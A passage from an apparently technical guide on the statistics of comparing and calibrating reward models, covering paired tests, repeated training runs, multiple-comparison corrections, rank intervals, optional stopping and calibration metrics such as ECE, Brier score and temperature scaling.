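The first leaderboard was version 1 of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Comparing five models with seven or eight billion parameters on each of four tasks gave 40 pairs, and 11 of them were unresolved. These were all seven pairs with a gap of two points or less and four of the ten with a gap between two and five points. All 23 pairs with larger gaps were resolved.

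The second was the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 exam-style questions. Four of the nine pairs of neighbouring models were unresolved, rising to six when Kotawala treated the benchmark's 14 subjects as clusters. The models ranked fourth and fifth were 6.6 points apart. Distinguishing them required 433 questions if questions were independent, but 13,621 with clustering, because the gap varied a lot between subjects. The correlation within subjects was only 0.036, but with an average of 859 questions per subject, it produced a design effect of 31.5.

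Redrawing the 14 subjects at random left five or six pairs unresolved in 99.9% of 1,000 trials, so one odd subject is unlikely to explain the change. The higher count is the right one for a claim that one model would also lead on other subjects. A ranking of the models on these 14 subjects in these proportions doesn't need the correction, just as the fixed categories of *RewardBench 2* don't widen its interval.

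A pair can also be unresolved even when its gap is statistically significant. The study counts a pair as resolved only if its gap is at least 2.80 standard errors, while significance at the 5% level requires 1.96. The models ranked eighth and ninth on MMLU-Pro split their discordant questions 787 to 684 (p = 0.007), yet they are one of the four unresolved pairs. The study therefore doesn't imply that four of the nine rankings could easily be chance.

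To check the formula, Kotawala took three pairs from the first leaderboard with gaps of 6.3 to 10.1 points, drew 1,000 random samples of N* questions for each, and ran McNemar's test on every sample. The test detected the difference in 79.6% to 82.7% of samples, close to the intended 80%. With 20% fewer questions the rate was 69% to 72%, and with 20% more it was 88% or 89%. This confirms the arithmetic for fairly large gaps, but not the accuracy of the observed gaps, because the samples came from the same data.

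The study also reports that pairing reduced the required number of comparisons by a median factor of 2.15. The reduction is real, but the study attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, whose sample-size formula explicitly assumes a paired analysis.

None of these systems was a reward model, but the formula still applies to reward models because it requires only a right-or-wrong result from each model on the same items. The counts of unresolved pairs can't be carried over, because they depend on how close the ranked models are and how often they disagree. On MMLU-Pro alone, the correlation between neighbouring models ranged from 0.45 to 0.99. A reward-model leaderboard would need its own analysis, which is possible only if its maintainers publish each model's result on every comparison.

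### Overlapping intervals

Two reward models can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap, so checking for overlap, as readers often do, can miss a difference. In the example with 1,028 shared comparisons, the 95% intervals run from 62.1% to 67.9% for A and from 57.0% to 63.0% for B. They overlap, but the standard error of the gap is 1.8 points, so the paired test gives a z of 2.80 and a p-value of 0.005. The 95% interval for the gap runs from 1.5 to 8.5 points.

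Requiring two reward models' confidence intervals not to overlap is too strict a test of whether the models differ. The intervals don't overlap only when the gap between the two estimates exceeds the sum of the half-widths. Even for independent test sets, the standard error of the difference is smaller than the sum of the two standard errors. It is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is about 30% less than the plain sum when the two are equal. On shared comparisons, the correlation between the models' results usually reduces it further. The difference is significant if normal intervals don't overlap, but it can also be significant if they do.

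No adjustment to the width of each model's interval can fix this for a whole leaderboard. Wang gives the example of two models with nearly identical answers and a third with very different ones. The standard error of the gap is small for the similar pair and large for either of them against the third, and one error bar per model can't express both. A leaderboard can instead publish the gap and its interval for each pair that matters. (Testing many pairs also produces more false alarms, which calls for a separate correction.)

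### Power computed from the observed gap

After a test finds no significant difference, researchers sometimes put the observed gap into the power formula to see whether the test was large enough. Card and colleagues' warning against this follows from the formula. Apart from a negligible term, observed power is

$$\Phi\big(|z| - 1.96\big)$$

where Φ gives the share of the normal curve below a point and z is the test statistic that also determines the p-value. A p-value of 0.20 always means an observed power of about 25%, 0.05 means 50%, and 0.005 means 80%, whatever the models or the number of comparisons.

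Calculating observed power is most misleading when it is used to support the claim that two models are equal. A non-significant result always has an observed power below 50%, so the calculation will always make the test look too small. It therefore can't show that the test had high power and still found no difference, as the argument for equality requires.

Kotawala cites Hoenig and Heisey's 2001 critique of this practice and says the study doesn't use observed power to judge whether a ranking is true. But when N* is calculated from the observed gap, the ratio of a benchmark's size to N* equals z²/7.85, and Kotawala acknowledges that for a single pair this ratio contains no more information than the p-value. N* is also unstable when the gap is close to zero. One pair of models split 241 discordant questions 121 to 120, which gives an N* of about 2.4 million, although a single question going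 the other way would have reversed the ranking.

A useful power calculation starts from the smallest gap that would change a decision, such as two points, and uses the data only to estimate the discordant share. For a test of 500 comparisons with 10% discordant, the minimum detectable effect is about four points, whether the observed gap was zero or three points.

To show that two reward models are about equally accurate, researchers need an equivalence test, the two-sided counterpart of the non-inferiority test. The models pass if the 90% confidence interval for the difference in their accuracy lies entirely within a margin, such as two percentage points either way. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) plans such tests for language models before and after compression. It notes that when the true difference is zero, the paired standard deviation is √d, where d is the rate at which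 the models disagree, so the required sample size depends on d and not on how hard the benchmark is.

The paper's formula uses z values of 1.645 and 0.842 and is meant to give 80% power. But the interval has to stay within the margin on both sides, and with those values it does so only 60% of the time. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 gives the intended 80%. For two reward models that disagree on 10% of comparisons, with a two-point margin, this raises the number of comparisons needed from 1,546 to 2,142.

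### Using the score margins

McNemar's test, like pairwise accuracy, doesn't account for how far apart the scores are. A more sensitive test uses the margin, which is the preferred output's score minus the rejected output's score. The researcher subtracts B's margin from A's on each comparison and tests whether the average difference is zero, usually with a paired t-test. An alternative, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, ranks the differences by size, so a few extreme values have less influence.

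In the length example, suppose the researcher divides each model's margins by the standard deviation of its score differences. The average margin is then 0.72 for the healthy model and 0.64 for the faulty one. The difference between the two models' margins varies so little that about 40 comparisons are enough to detect it, compared with 128 for McNemar's test.

Without that rescaling, the margin test could not detect the length bias with any number of comparisons. Length is unrelated to quality in this example, so its effect on the margins averages out to zero, and the two models have the same average raw margin. Doubling all the faulty model's scores would make it look like the better model on this test, though its accuracy would not change.

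Score scales differ between real reward models too. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models trained on the same roughly 50,000 comparisons. The variance of the ten models' scores for the same response averaged more than 4 on each of four test sets. Some of that variance may come from a constant added to all of one model's scores, which cancels in the margin between two responses. But *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) trained ten reward models on the same comparisons in different orders and found that, for a minority of comparisons, the margins also differed widely between models.

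Dividing by the standard deviation removes differences of scale, but the margin test still doesn't measure accuracy. A model can have the larger average margin because it is very confident about easy comparisons, even if it gets more of the hard ones wrong. Converting margins into predicted probabilities puts both models on a common scale, but the result depends on calibration as well as ranking. Researchers should use McNemar's test for claims about accuracy. If they also report a margin test, they should choose the scaling before seeing the results, since a different choice can reverse the conclusion.

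## Why comparing training methods needs repeated training runs

McNemar's test compares two finished reward models, but a claim about a training method concerns the average over many training runs. For example, *RewardBench 2* claims that training for more than one pass through the data can help, contrary to the usual advice.

A new random seed changes a reward model's starting weights and the order of its training data, and a new sample of training comparisons changes more. Suppose true accuracy varies between runs of one method with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Two runs then differ by 1.1 points on average. If the two models disagree on 10% of comparisons, a paired test on 2,000 shared comparisons finds a significant difference between the models 38% of the time. That rises to 67% with 10,000 comparisons and 89% with 100,000.

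These results are correct about the two models, since one really is more accurate. But if the researcher had made a useless change to the method before the second run, the same test would seem to show that the change mattered. A larger test set would make this mistake more likely.

### Runs and comparisons in one formula

A fair test trains k reward models with each method, scores them all on the same n comparisons, and compares the two average accuracies. The variance of the measured gap has two parts:

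$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{gap}) \approx \frac{2\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{V}{n}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of true accuracy between runs, which the formula assumes is the same for both methods. V measures how much the gap between the methods varies from one comparison to the next, and has the same role as the discordant share did for two single models. Adding comparisons reduces only the second term. The table gives the standard error of the gap in percentage points when σ is 1 point and V is 0.10.

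| Runs per method | 500 comparisons | 2,000 | 10,000 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

With three runs per method, going from 10,000 comparisons to an unlimited number reduces the standard error by less than a tenth of a point. Adding seven runs per method would reduce it by more than a third.

The researcher also has to estimate σ from the runs, and a few runs give a poor estimate. If three runs have a measured standard deviation of 1 point, the 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from 0.5 to 6.3 points. A t-test accounts for this uncertainty by raising the threshold for significance, which with three runs per method goes from 1.96 standard errors to 2.78. On an unlimited test set, the gap between methods must then exceed 2.78 × √(2/3) = 2.3 points to be significant. If the researcher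 knew σ in advance, 1.6 points would be enough.

| Runs per method | Smallest significant gap | Gap detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 points | 5.7 points |
| 3 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

These figures assume a σ of 1 point and unlimited comparisons. The gaps are proportional to σ, so they halve if σ is half a point. Detecting a one-point gap with 80% power takes 17 runs per method when σ is 1 point.

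Researchers can pair runs as well as comparisons. If the first run of each method uses the same sample of training data, any luck in that sample affects both methods and partly cancels when they are compared. But a paired t-test has fewer degrees of freedom than an unpaired one, so with three runs per method it can detect a smaller gap only if the correlation between paired runs is above about 0.58. With 30 runs, as Kaufmann and colleagues used for *ResponseRank*, the lost degrees of freedom hardly matter.

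A t-test on the runs' accuracies covers the first term of the formula but not all of the second, because every run faces the same comparisons. It is also common to leave out the first term. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and video, reports that three runs of one model with different seeds varied by less than half a point. It warns readers not to treat this as a confidence interval, since all three runs answered the same items and the choice of items was the larger source of error. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) finds standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds on maths tests, with the largest on sets of 30 and 40 problems. Neither figure can be used for σ, because in both papers the seeds changed only the test and not the trained model.

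According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, a single training run with one seed is enough to measure something like processing speed, if the researcher repeats the measurement enough times within that run, but it is not evidence for a two-point gain in accuracy or for the claim that a method is stable.

### How much reward models trained alike differ

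*Helping or Herding?* provides the most useful measurements of σ. For each of three model sizes, the study pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each copy into a reward model five times. On two preference tasks (summaries and assistant dialogues), the standard deviation of validation accuracy across the 25 models of each size was between 0.3 and 0.8 points. With that much variation, three runs per method and an unlimited test set, the smallest significant gap between two methods would be between 0.7 and 1.8 points.

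Even these small spreads can hide a real effect. On the dialogues, reward models with 770 million parameters averaged 68.5% accuracy and those with 3 billion averaged 69.2%, with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.6 percentage points. If accuracy follows a normal curve, a researcher who trained one model of each size would find the smaller one more accurate about one time in six.

The 25 models are also not independent runs, because each group of five shares a pretrained model. If most of the variation came from pretraining, each size would have an effective sample of only about five, and the 0.7-point difference would no longer be significant. For the same reason, repeated runs only support claims about the factors that varied between them. Reshuffling the training data ten times tests whether a result depends on the order of the data, but not whether it would hold for another pretrained model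 or another set of annotators.

Part of the measured spread between training runs is test noise, and that part can be large when a language model samples its answers. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) sorts problems by difficulty using 32 sampled answers to each. Lists made from two independently trained models had an overlap of 0.75, where 1 would mean identical lists. Testing one model twice gave an overlap of 0.80, so about four fifths of the apparent disagreement between training runs came from test noise.

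Most reward models give the same response the same score every time, but chance still affects which comparisons each trained model gets right. If two equally accurate models disagree on 20% of a 5,000-comparison validation set, their measured accuracies will typically have a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points. In general, this noise has variance d/(2n), where d is the share of comparisons on which the models disagree and n is the number of comparisons. Subtracting it from the measured variance gives an estimate of σ², the variance in true accuracy between runs. The spreads in *Helping or Herding?* may therefore overstate the differences in true accuracy.

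The agreement didn't extend to unfamiliar outputs. When two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 outputs, they picked the same one only 39% to 45% of the time. Models from the same pretraining run agreed 55% to 70% of the time, and chance would give 6%. One explanation, from *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), is that the training data hardly constrain a reward model's scores in situations they don't cover, so runs that fit the data equally well can score those situations very differently. Enough runs to support a claim about held-out accuracy may be too few to support a claim about which outputs a reward model selects.

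*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* trained ten reward models on the same comparisons in different orders, and its results show which preferences change between runs. For a request for a singer's home address, the refusal scored an average of 9.16 higher than the answer that offered one, with a standard deviation of 0.99, so every run would agree. For two nearly identical replies to a question about a running routine, the average margin was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.22, so which reply a run prefers is nearly random. Margins varied most for the pairs with the largest average margins in either direction, but the preferred reply in those pairs seldom changes, so a wide spread in margins doesn't by itself mean a wide spread in accuracy.

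The ten reward models in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* are output layers on one shared language model, according to the paper's appendix, although the paper calls them independently trained. The researchers had already trained the shared model on the same data and then frozen it. Disagreement among the ten models therefore doesn't include the variation that would come from retraining the whole model.

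Recent studies of language models, as opposed to reward models, often find larger spreads. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), which tests AI agents that try to improve language models, reports standard deviations over three training seeds that are mostly between 1 and 3 points but reach 6.9 on programming tasks. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated its training method, changing only the seed, and found that the variation from training was roughly twice the sampling error that researchers usually quote. σ is therefore worth measuring for each new task, since a value from one kind of model may be several times too small for another.

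Three runs per method can leave even a seemingly clear result in doubt. *PRIOR* (2026) compares two sets of initial training data for a model that answers questions about images. After reinforcement learning, the model averaged 69.6% over three seeds with the first set (standard deviation 0.2 points) and 67.5% with the second (standard deviation 1.1 points). The first set was ahead in every run. A t-test that assumes equal spreads gives a p-value of 0.03, but one that allows for unequal spreads gives 0.07.

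### Exaggerated gaps and wrong signs

With three runs per method, a σ of 1 point and 2,000 comparisons, a true gap of one point is about one standard error. A test with so little power will usually miss the gap, and its significant results overstate it, as Card and colleagues found for language tasks. In a simple normal test, the average significant result here is about 2.5 times the true gap, and a few results are significant in the wrong direction.

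| True gap, in standard errors | Power | Average exaggeration when significant | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 4.8 times | 9% |
| 1 | 17% | 2.5 times | 0.9% |
| 2 | 52% | 1.4 times | under 0.01% |
| 2.8 | 80% | 1.1 times | practically none |

Statisticians call these Type M (magnitude) and Type S (sign) errors, terms that Andrew Gelman and John Carlin popularised in a 2014 paper. A t-test with only three runs per method has even less power than the table shows. If journals and blog posts mostly report significant improvements, readers will see a one-point gain reported as two or three points, and the next team to try the method will probably get a smaller gain than it expected.

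Wrong signs are far more common when researchers skip the test and compare one run of each method. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained models with two reward objectives, three seeds each, and measured how strongly each model's behaviour depended on its written reasoning. The objective that rewarded accuracy gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and the one that rewarded faithful reasoning gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. Of the nine possible pairs with one run of each, the faithfulness objective has the larger effect in six, by as much as 0.18, the accuracy objective has the larger effect in two, and one is a tie. Every effect was statistically significant against that run's own controls, but this again is evidence about one trained model and provides little evidence about the objective.

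More runs are the main remedy for both errors. A team that can't do more runs can at least publish the estimated gap with its confidence interval whether or not the result is significant, because the exaggeration comes from selecting significant results. A second set of runs with fresh seeds also gives an estimate unaffected by that selection, provided the team reports it separately instead of pooling it with the first.

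### Reporting the best run

Suppose a researcher trains five reward models with a new method, reports the best one, and compares it with a single run of the old method. If the two methods are identical, the new one will still score higher five times out of six, because each of the six runs is equally likely to be the best and five of them used the new method. On average, the best of three runs scores 0.85 standard deviations above the method's mean, the best of five 1.16, and the best of ten 1.54.

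A researcher comparing training methods should report the mean and standard deviation of the scores across all runs. It is fine to choose the best run for actual use, but its accuracy should be measured on comparisons that weren't used to choose it. Otherwise its score will be inflated by luck on the test items. For example, if 20 models are equally accurate and any two of them disagree on 20% of 500 comparisons, the top scorer will appear about 2.6 percentage points more accurate than the average.

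In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) turned 40 language models into reward models, trying ten learning rates for each and saving a copy every 20 training steps. They kept selection separate from scoring by choosing among the copies on validation accuracy and reporting results on a different benchmark of 2,985 comparisons. Every language model had the same ten attempts, so none gained from extra tries. The best base models beat the usual choice of similar size by 3% to 14%. A 14% gain is much too large to come from run-to-run spreads of about a point, but a 3% gain, perhaps two points of accuracy, would need repeated runs to confirm.

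### Testing many variants

If a researcher tests 20 changes to a training method that have no effect, each at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Holm's 1979 correction keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. For m tests, the researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. The researcher stops at the first p-value that is above its threshold.

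The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, from 1995, is more lenient. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported findings that are false. For m tests, it finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × i/m, then counts the tests with the i smallest p-values as findings. The guarantee holds when the tests are independent and for some kinds of positive correlation between them.

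Suppose that five variants have p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.020, 0.045 and 0.40 against the same baseline. Without correction, four are significant at the 0.05 level. The Benjamini-Hochberg limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, which leave three. Holm's limits are 0.01, 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, which leave two. Holm's procedure suits a paper that will recommend a variant. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which controls the false discovery rate, suits an early search because the team will retest the selected variants with new runs.

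Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't always change the conclusion. Ahrabian and colleagues also checked whether scores on 33 common language-model benchmarks predict how good a reward model will be. With 40 models, they counted any correlation above 0.316 as significant. If none of the benchmarks were related to reward-model quality, we would expect one or two of the 33 to pass that threshold by chance. Dividing the significance level by 33, the strictest step in Holm's procedure, raises the threshold to about 0.49, but many of their correlations were 0.8 or higher.

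### Intervals for ranks

A leaderboard compares every pair of models. *RewardBench 2* lists 21 top models, which makes 210 pairs. Even if all the models were equally good, about ten of those pairs would appear significantly different at the 5% level. The models in eighth to fifteenth place score between 76.7% and 75.3%, so their order could easily change with another set of prompts.

A rank interval shows this uncertainty as a range of places. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) build each model's interval from paired tests, applying Holm's correction across all the tests that involve that model. In a ranking of 21 models, a model that is significantly worse than seven others and significantly better than six has an interval from eighth to fifteenth place.

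In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, when some models were exactly tied, intervals made by bootstrapping the ranks contained a model's true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for the test-based intervals. (A tied model has several true ranks, such as third to fifth, and the interval must include them all.) The guarantee for the test-based intervals applies to each model separately, and Neuhof and Benjamini warn that it doesn't extend to a model chosen because of its rank.

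They also propose a wider interval that predicts a model's rank on a new task, based on how its rank intervals vary across the existing tasks. Their example covers 44 models on 51 tabular datasets. The error rates they chose, 5% for each task and 50% across tasks, guarantee only 45% coverage, rather than the usual 95%.

Rank intervals based on test comparisons apply to the particular models that were trained. To rank training methods, the researcher has to train several models with each method and run the underlying tests on the accuracies from those runs. With three runs per method, most of the intervals will be wide.

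### Stopping when the result looks good

Card and colleagues warn against adding comparisons until the result is significant, and the same warning applies to training runs. Suppose two reward models are equally accurate, and a researcher tests for a difference after every 100 comparisons, planning to stop at the first p-value below 0.05. The chance of a false alarm is 14% with five tests, 19% with ten, and 25% with 20. Simulated comparisons take so little compute that the researcher can usually fix a large number at the start and test once. Training runs are expensive, so a team with a p-value of 0.08 after three runs will be tempted to add a fourth.

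One remedy is to plan in advance when to check the results. For five equally spaced checks, a standard design by Stuart Pocock keeps the overall false alarm rate at 5% by requiring a p-value below 0.016 to declare a difference at any check. The maximum sample has to be about 23% larger than for a single test with the same 80% power, but the team can stop early if the difference is large.

Other tests remain valid whenever the researcher stops, without any plan for the looks. A simple one for two reward models uses their discordant comparisons. After A has won b of them and B has won c, the researcher computes

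$$E = 2^{\,b+c}\,\frac{b!\,c!}{(b+c+1)!}$$

E starts at 1. If the models are equally accurate and the comparisons are independent, the chance that E ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the researcher checks. In the earlier example, where 30 discordant comparisons split 20 to 10, E is only 1.15. At the same two-to-one ratio, E passes 20 when the split is 60 to 30. An approximate McNemar test planned for a fixed sample would be significant at 24 to 12, so being able to stop at any time raises the number of discordant comparisons needed here from 36 to 90.

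A plan written before the first run protects against several of these problems. It should specify the methods, the number of runs and comparisons, and the smallest gap worth detecting. It should also specify the one measure and test that will decide the question, because switching from accuracy to score margins can reverse a result. The plan should state which parts of training will vary between runs and how the team will correct for testing several variants. It also needs a rule for runs that crash or fail to learn, because dropping them raises the average of whichever method fails more often.

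## What calibration means for a reward model and how it is measured

The tests described so far measure how often a reward model picks the preferred output, but they don't measure its confidence. A reward model is calibrated if the probabilities it predicts match how often outputs actually win. For example, outputs that it gives a 75% chance of winning should win 75% of the time.

Suppose reward model A scores 20 comparisons. In ten of them the scores are close, and the higher-scoring output has a predicted 60% chance of being preferred. In the other ten, that chance is 90%. Model B's scores are twice A's. Doubling the gap between two scores squares the odds, so 60% (odds of 1.5 to 1) becomes 69.2%, and 90% (9 to 1) becomes 98.8%.

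| | A predicts | B predicts | Judge agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten close comparisons | 60% | 69.2% | 6 of 10 |
| Ten clear comparisons | 90% | 98.8% | 9 of 10 |

Both models are right in 15 of the 20 comparisons, but A is calibrated and B is overconfident. Real samples this small would rarely match the predictions this closely. No accuracy test can distinguish the two models, because they score the same output higher in every comparison. McNemar's test, for example, counts the comparisons where only one model is right, and here there are none.

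### Four measures on the same 20 comparisons

A reliability diagram shows the problem. To draw one, a researcher sorts the comparisons into bins by predicted probability, often ten bins of equal width, and plots each bin's observed rate against its average prediction. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, as A's do. B's points, (69.2%, 60%) and (98.8%, 90%), lie below it. Anthropic published such diagrams in 2022 for the preference models behind its early assistant, but those models are too old to show how current ones behave.

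Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of comparisons in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{observed rate}_m - \text{average prediction}_m\big|$$

A's ECE is 0. B's is 0.5 × 0.092 + 0.5 × 0.088 = 0.090, or nine percentage points. (In a real sample, chance alone lifts ECE above zero, even for a perfectly calibrated model.)

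The Brier score and log loss need no bins. Let p be the predicted probability that a particular output wins, and let y be 1 if the judge picks it and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac1n\sum (p-y)^2, \qquad \text{log loss} = -\frac1n\sum\big[y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\big]$$

For A, the close comparisons contribute 6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6² = 2.40 to the Brier sum, and the clear ones contribute 9 × 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.90. Dividing the total by 20 gives a Brier score of 0.165. A's log loss, which is the training loss computed on test comparisons, is 0.499. The table also includes two less useful models for comparison.

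| Model | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.165 | 0.499 |
| B (A's scores doubled) | 0.090 | 0.173 | 0.572 |
| Same favourites, always at 75% | 0 | 0.188 | 0.562 |
| Equal scores for every output | 0 | 0.250 | 0.693 |

A low ECE therefore doesn't show that a model is useful. The model in the last row is perfectly calibrated even though it has learned nothing. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) point out this weakness of measures based on bins. They also note that the Brier score has the opposite problem, because it is usually above zero even when a model is perfectly calibrated. A Brier score of 0.165 could come from a calibrated model on hard comparisons or a miscalibrated model on easy ones.

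The Brier score and log loss are both strictly proper, meaning a model gets the best average score only by predicting the true probability. But they can rank two imperfect models differently. B does better than the constant 75% model on the Brier score and worse on log loss. One mistake, made at 98.8% confidence, accounts for 39% of B's total log loss, whereas no mistake can add more than 1 to the Brier sum.

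### Temperature scaling

Since multiplying all the scores by a constant changes the probabilities and leaves every ranking alone, a researcher can repair some miscalibration without touching accuracy. Temperature scaling divides every score gap by a number T:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(A)-r(B)}{T}\right)$$

Setting T above 1 pulls predictions towards 50%, and T = 2 turns model B back into model A. The researcher chooses T on one set of held-out comparisons, usually by minimising log loss, and measures calibration on another.

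The correction can be large. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) applied the method to a language model's answers to two-way choice questions, choosing T to minimise ECE instead of log loss. The best T for Google's Gemma 3 12B was 3.3, which lowers a stated confidence of 99% to 80%.

Platt scaling fits an offset as well as a multiplier, using σ(a·r + b). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends it for converting single reward scores into probabilities of good quality, which requires quality labels for individual outputs. For comparisons the offset has to be zero, because swapping the two outputs must turn a prediction of p into 1 − p. Adding a constant to every score leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged, but multiplying the scores changes it, as the different log losses of A and B show. The guide's description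 of the scale of reward scores as unconstrained by this loss is therefore true only of the added constant.

A single number such as T can correct only an error that is roughly the same across all comparisons, so it can miss the planted length bias. With labels that follow the true reward and a suitable T, the faulty model is almost perfectly calibrated overall. But when it gives one output a 75% chance of winning, that output wins 61% of the time if it is the longer one and 100% of the time if it is the shorter one. These two groups average out to 75%, so the bias would show up in a separate reliability diagram for each group but not in a single diagram for all comparisons.

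*The Hitchhiker's Guide* warns that the same problem occurs between kinds of prompt, such as coding and creative writing. It adds that if a calibration is fitted before reinforcement learning, it goes out of date as the policy's outputs change. Park and colleagues found temperature scaling inadequate for process reward models, which score the intermediate steps of a solution, so they replaced the model's final layer and trained it on measured success rates.

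### When every label is 1

Preference datasets usually store each comparison with the preferred output first. If a researcher takes p as the probability that the first output wins, every label is 1, and the observed win rate in every bin is 100% whatever the model predicts. Expected calibration error (ECE) then equals 1 minus the average prediction.

On the 20 comparisons, this mistake gives the calibrated model A an ECE of 0.33 and the overconfident model B an ECE of 0.29, so the worse-calibrated model looks better. Multiplying the scores by larger and larger numbers would lower the ECE further, towards the error rate of 0.25.

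*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for testing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, fixes this by making the test set symmetric. It adds a flipped copy of each comparison with the opposite label. If A gives the preferred output a 60% chance, the copy records a 40% chance for the other output, which lost. The left half of the reliability diagram is then the right half rotated 180 degrees about the diagram's centre, and an overconfident model produces a line flatter than the diagonal.

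The flipped copies contain no new information, because the second probability follows from the first. Symmetrising turns 1,000 comparisons into 2,000 rows, but a confidence interval that treats those rows as independent would be about 30% too narrow. The researcher can avoid the duplication by always taking p as the probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred, as in the table of 20 comparisons. With an even number of equal-width bins, this gives the same ECE.

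An odd number of bins causes a different problem: on a symmetrised set, the middle bin's average prediction and observed rate are always both exactly 50%. With 15 bins, the middle one runs from 46.7% to 53.3%. A model whose predictions all fell in that range would have an ECE of zero, even if it were right 95% of the time and therefore badly underconfident.

The Brier score and log loss avoid these problems because each comparison contributes the same amount in either order. However, when a language model judges both outputs at once, its answers can depend on their order. A judge that gives 70% to whichever output comes first is inconsistent, and only running it in both orders reveals this. *Judging with Confidence* (2025), which trains language-model judges to predict preference probabilities, includes both orders in its training data.

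### Which probability the model should match

A statement such as "output A has a 70% chance of being preferred" is incomplete without specifying who is judging and how their votes are combined. Suppose 70% of a population of judges would choose A. A label from one randomly chosen judge favours A 70% of the time, the majority vote of five random judges does so 84% of the time, and the majority of the whole population always does. A reward model that predicts 70% is calibrated to individual labels, but it looks underconfident by 14 percentage points against majorities of five and by 30 against the population's majority.

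The same choice arises with simulated labellers. Bradley-Terry sampling behaves like one judge drawn at random from the population, while an oracle behaves like the population's majority. A reward model trained on oracle labels learns larger score gaps than the true reward has, because the labels make close calls look certain. Random flips in the test labels have the reverse effect. If the labeller flips 20% of the labels, a response that the model correctly gives a 95% chance of being preferred will be labelled the winner only 77% of the time.

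Human annotations can provide both kinds of target. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four datasets with several annotators per comparison and trains Bradley-Terry models on the share of votes and on the majority vote. *Judging with Confidence* calculates its test probabilities from ten answers by Gemini 2.5 Flash for each of 1,000 prompts, so a model that does well on this test is calibrated to Gemini's preferences and not necessarily to people's.

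*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) measured the error from training a model on majority labels instead of the full distribution of annotators' ratings, in a study of how severe people consider cyberbullying comments to be. The model had a Brier score of 0.294 against the full distribution. Recalibrating it without using that distribution lowered the score to 0.164, a little over half of the possible improvement. These numbers for severity ratings don't carry over to preference comparisons, but majority labels can differ from the full distribution in the same way whenever people disagree about the labels.

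Papers also use the name "Brier score" for two different quantities. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) measures the squared distance between the prediction and the share of annotators who choose each output, rather than a single label, because its group of reward models is meant to reproduce that share. If the true rates in the 20 comparisons are exactly 60% and 90%, model A's score becomes 0 instead of 0.165, and B's becomes 0.008 instead of 0.173. Both scores fall by 0.165 because this version leaves out the unavoidable randomness of single labels. Shares from a few annotators still contain some of that randomness. With five votes and a true rate of 70%, even a perfect prediction has an average squared error of 0.042.

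In a simulation that draws labels from a formula, the researcher knows the true rate for each comparison and can check the model's prediction against it. This is a stricter test than calibration. The model that always predicts 75% is calibrated across the 20 comparisons but is 15 points off on each one.

When the simulated labeller is a reward model, its calibration determines how noisy the labels are. An overconfident labeller assigns too few preference probabilities near 50%. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) therefore recalibrates open reward models by histogram binning before using them as labellers. This method sorts half of the dataset into bins and replaces every prediction in a bin with the preference rate observed in that bin.

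### Published measurements

ECE values from different papers are hard to compare because the probabilities often describe different events. *RewardUQ* measures calibration for the event of most interest here, that one output is preferred to another. It trained reward models from language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, using three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons each. On RewardBench, the predecessor of *RewardBench 2*, their ECE was typically below 0.10. The smaller models put most of their predictions near 50% and were slightly overconfident in the rest.

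That is a fairly good result, but it comes from models chosen partly for their calibration. The researchers kept only training settings with an ECE of at most 0.05 on about 1,000 validation comparisons. A reward model selected for accuracy alone might be less well calibrated.

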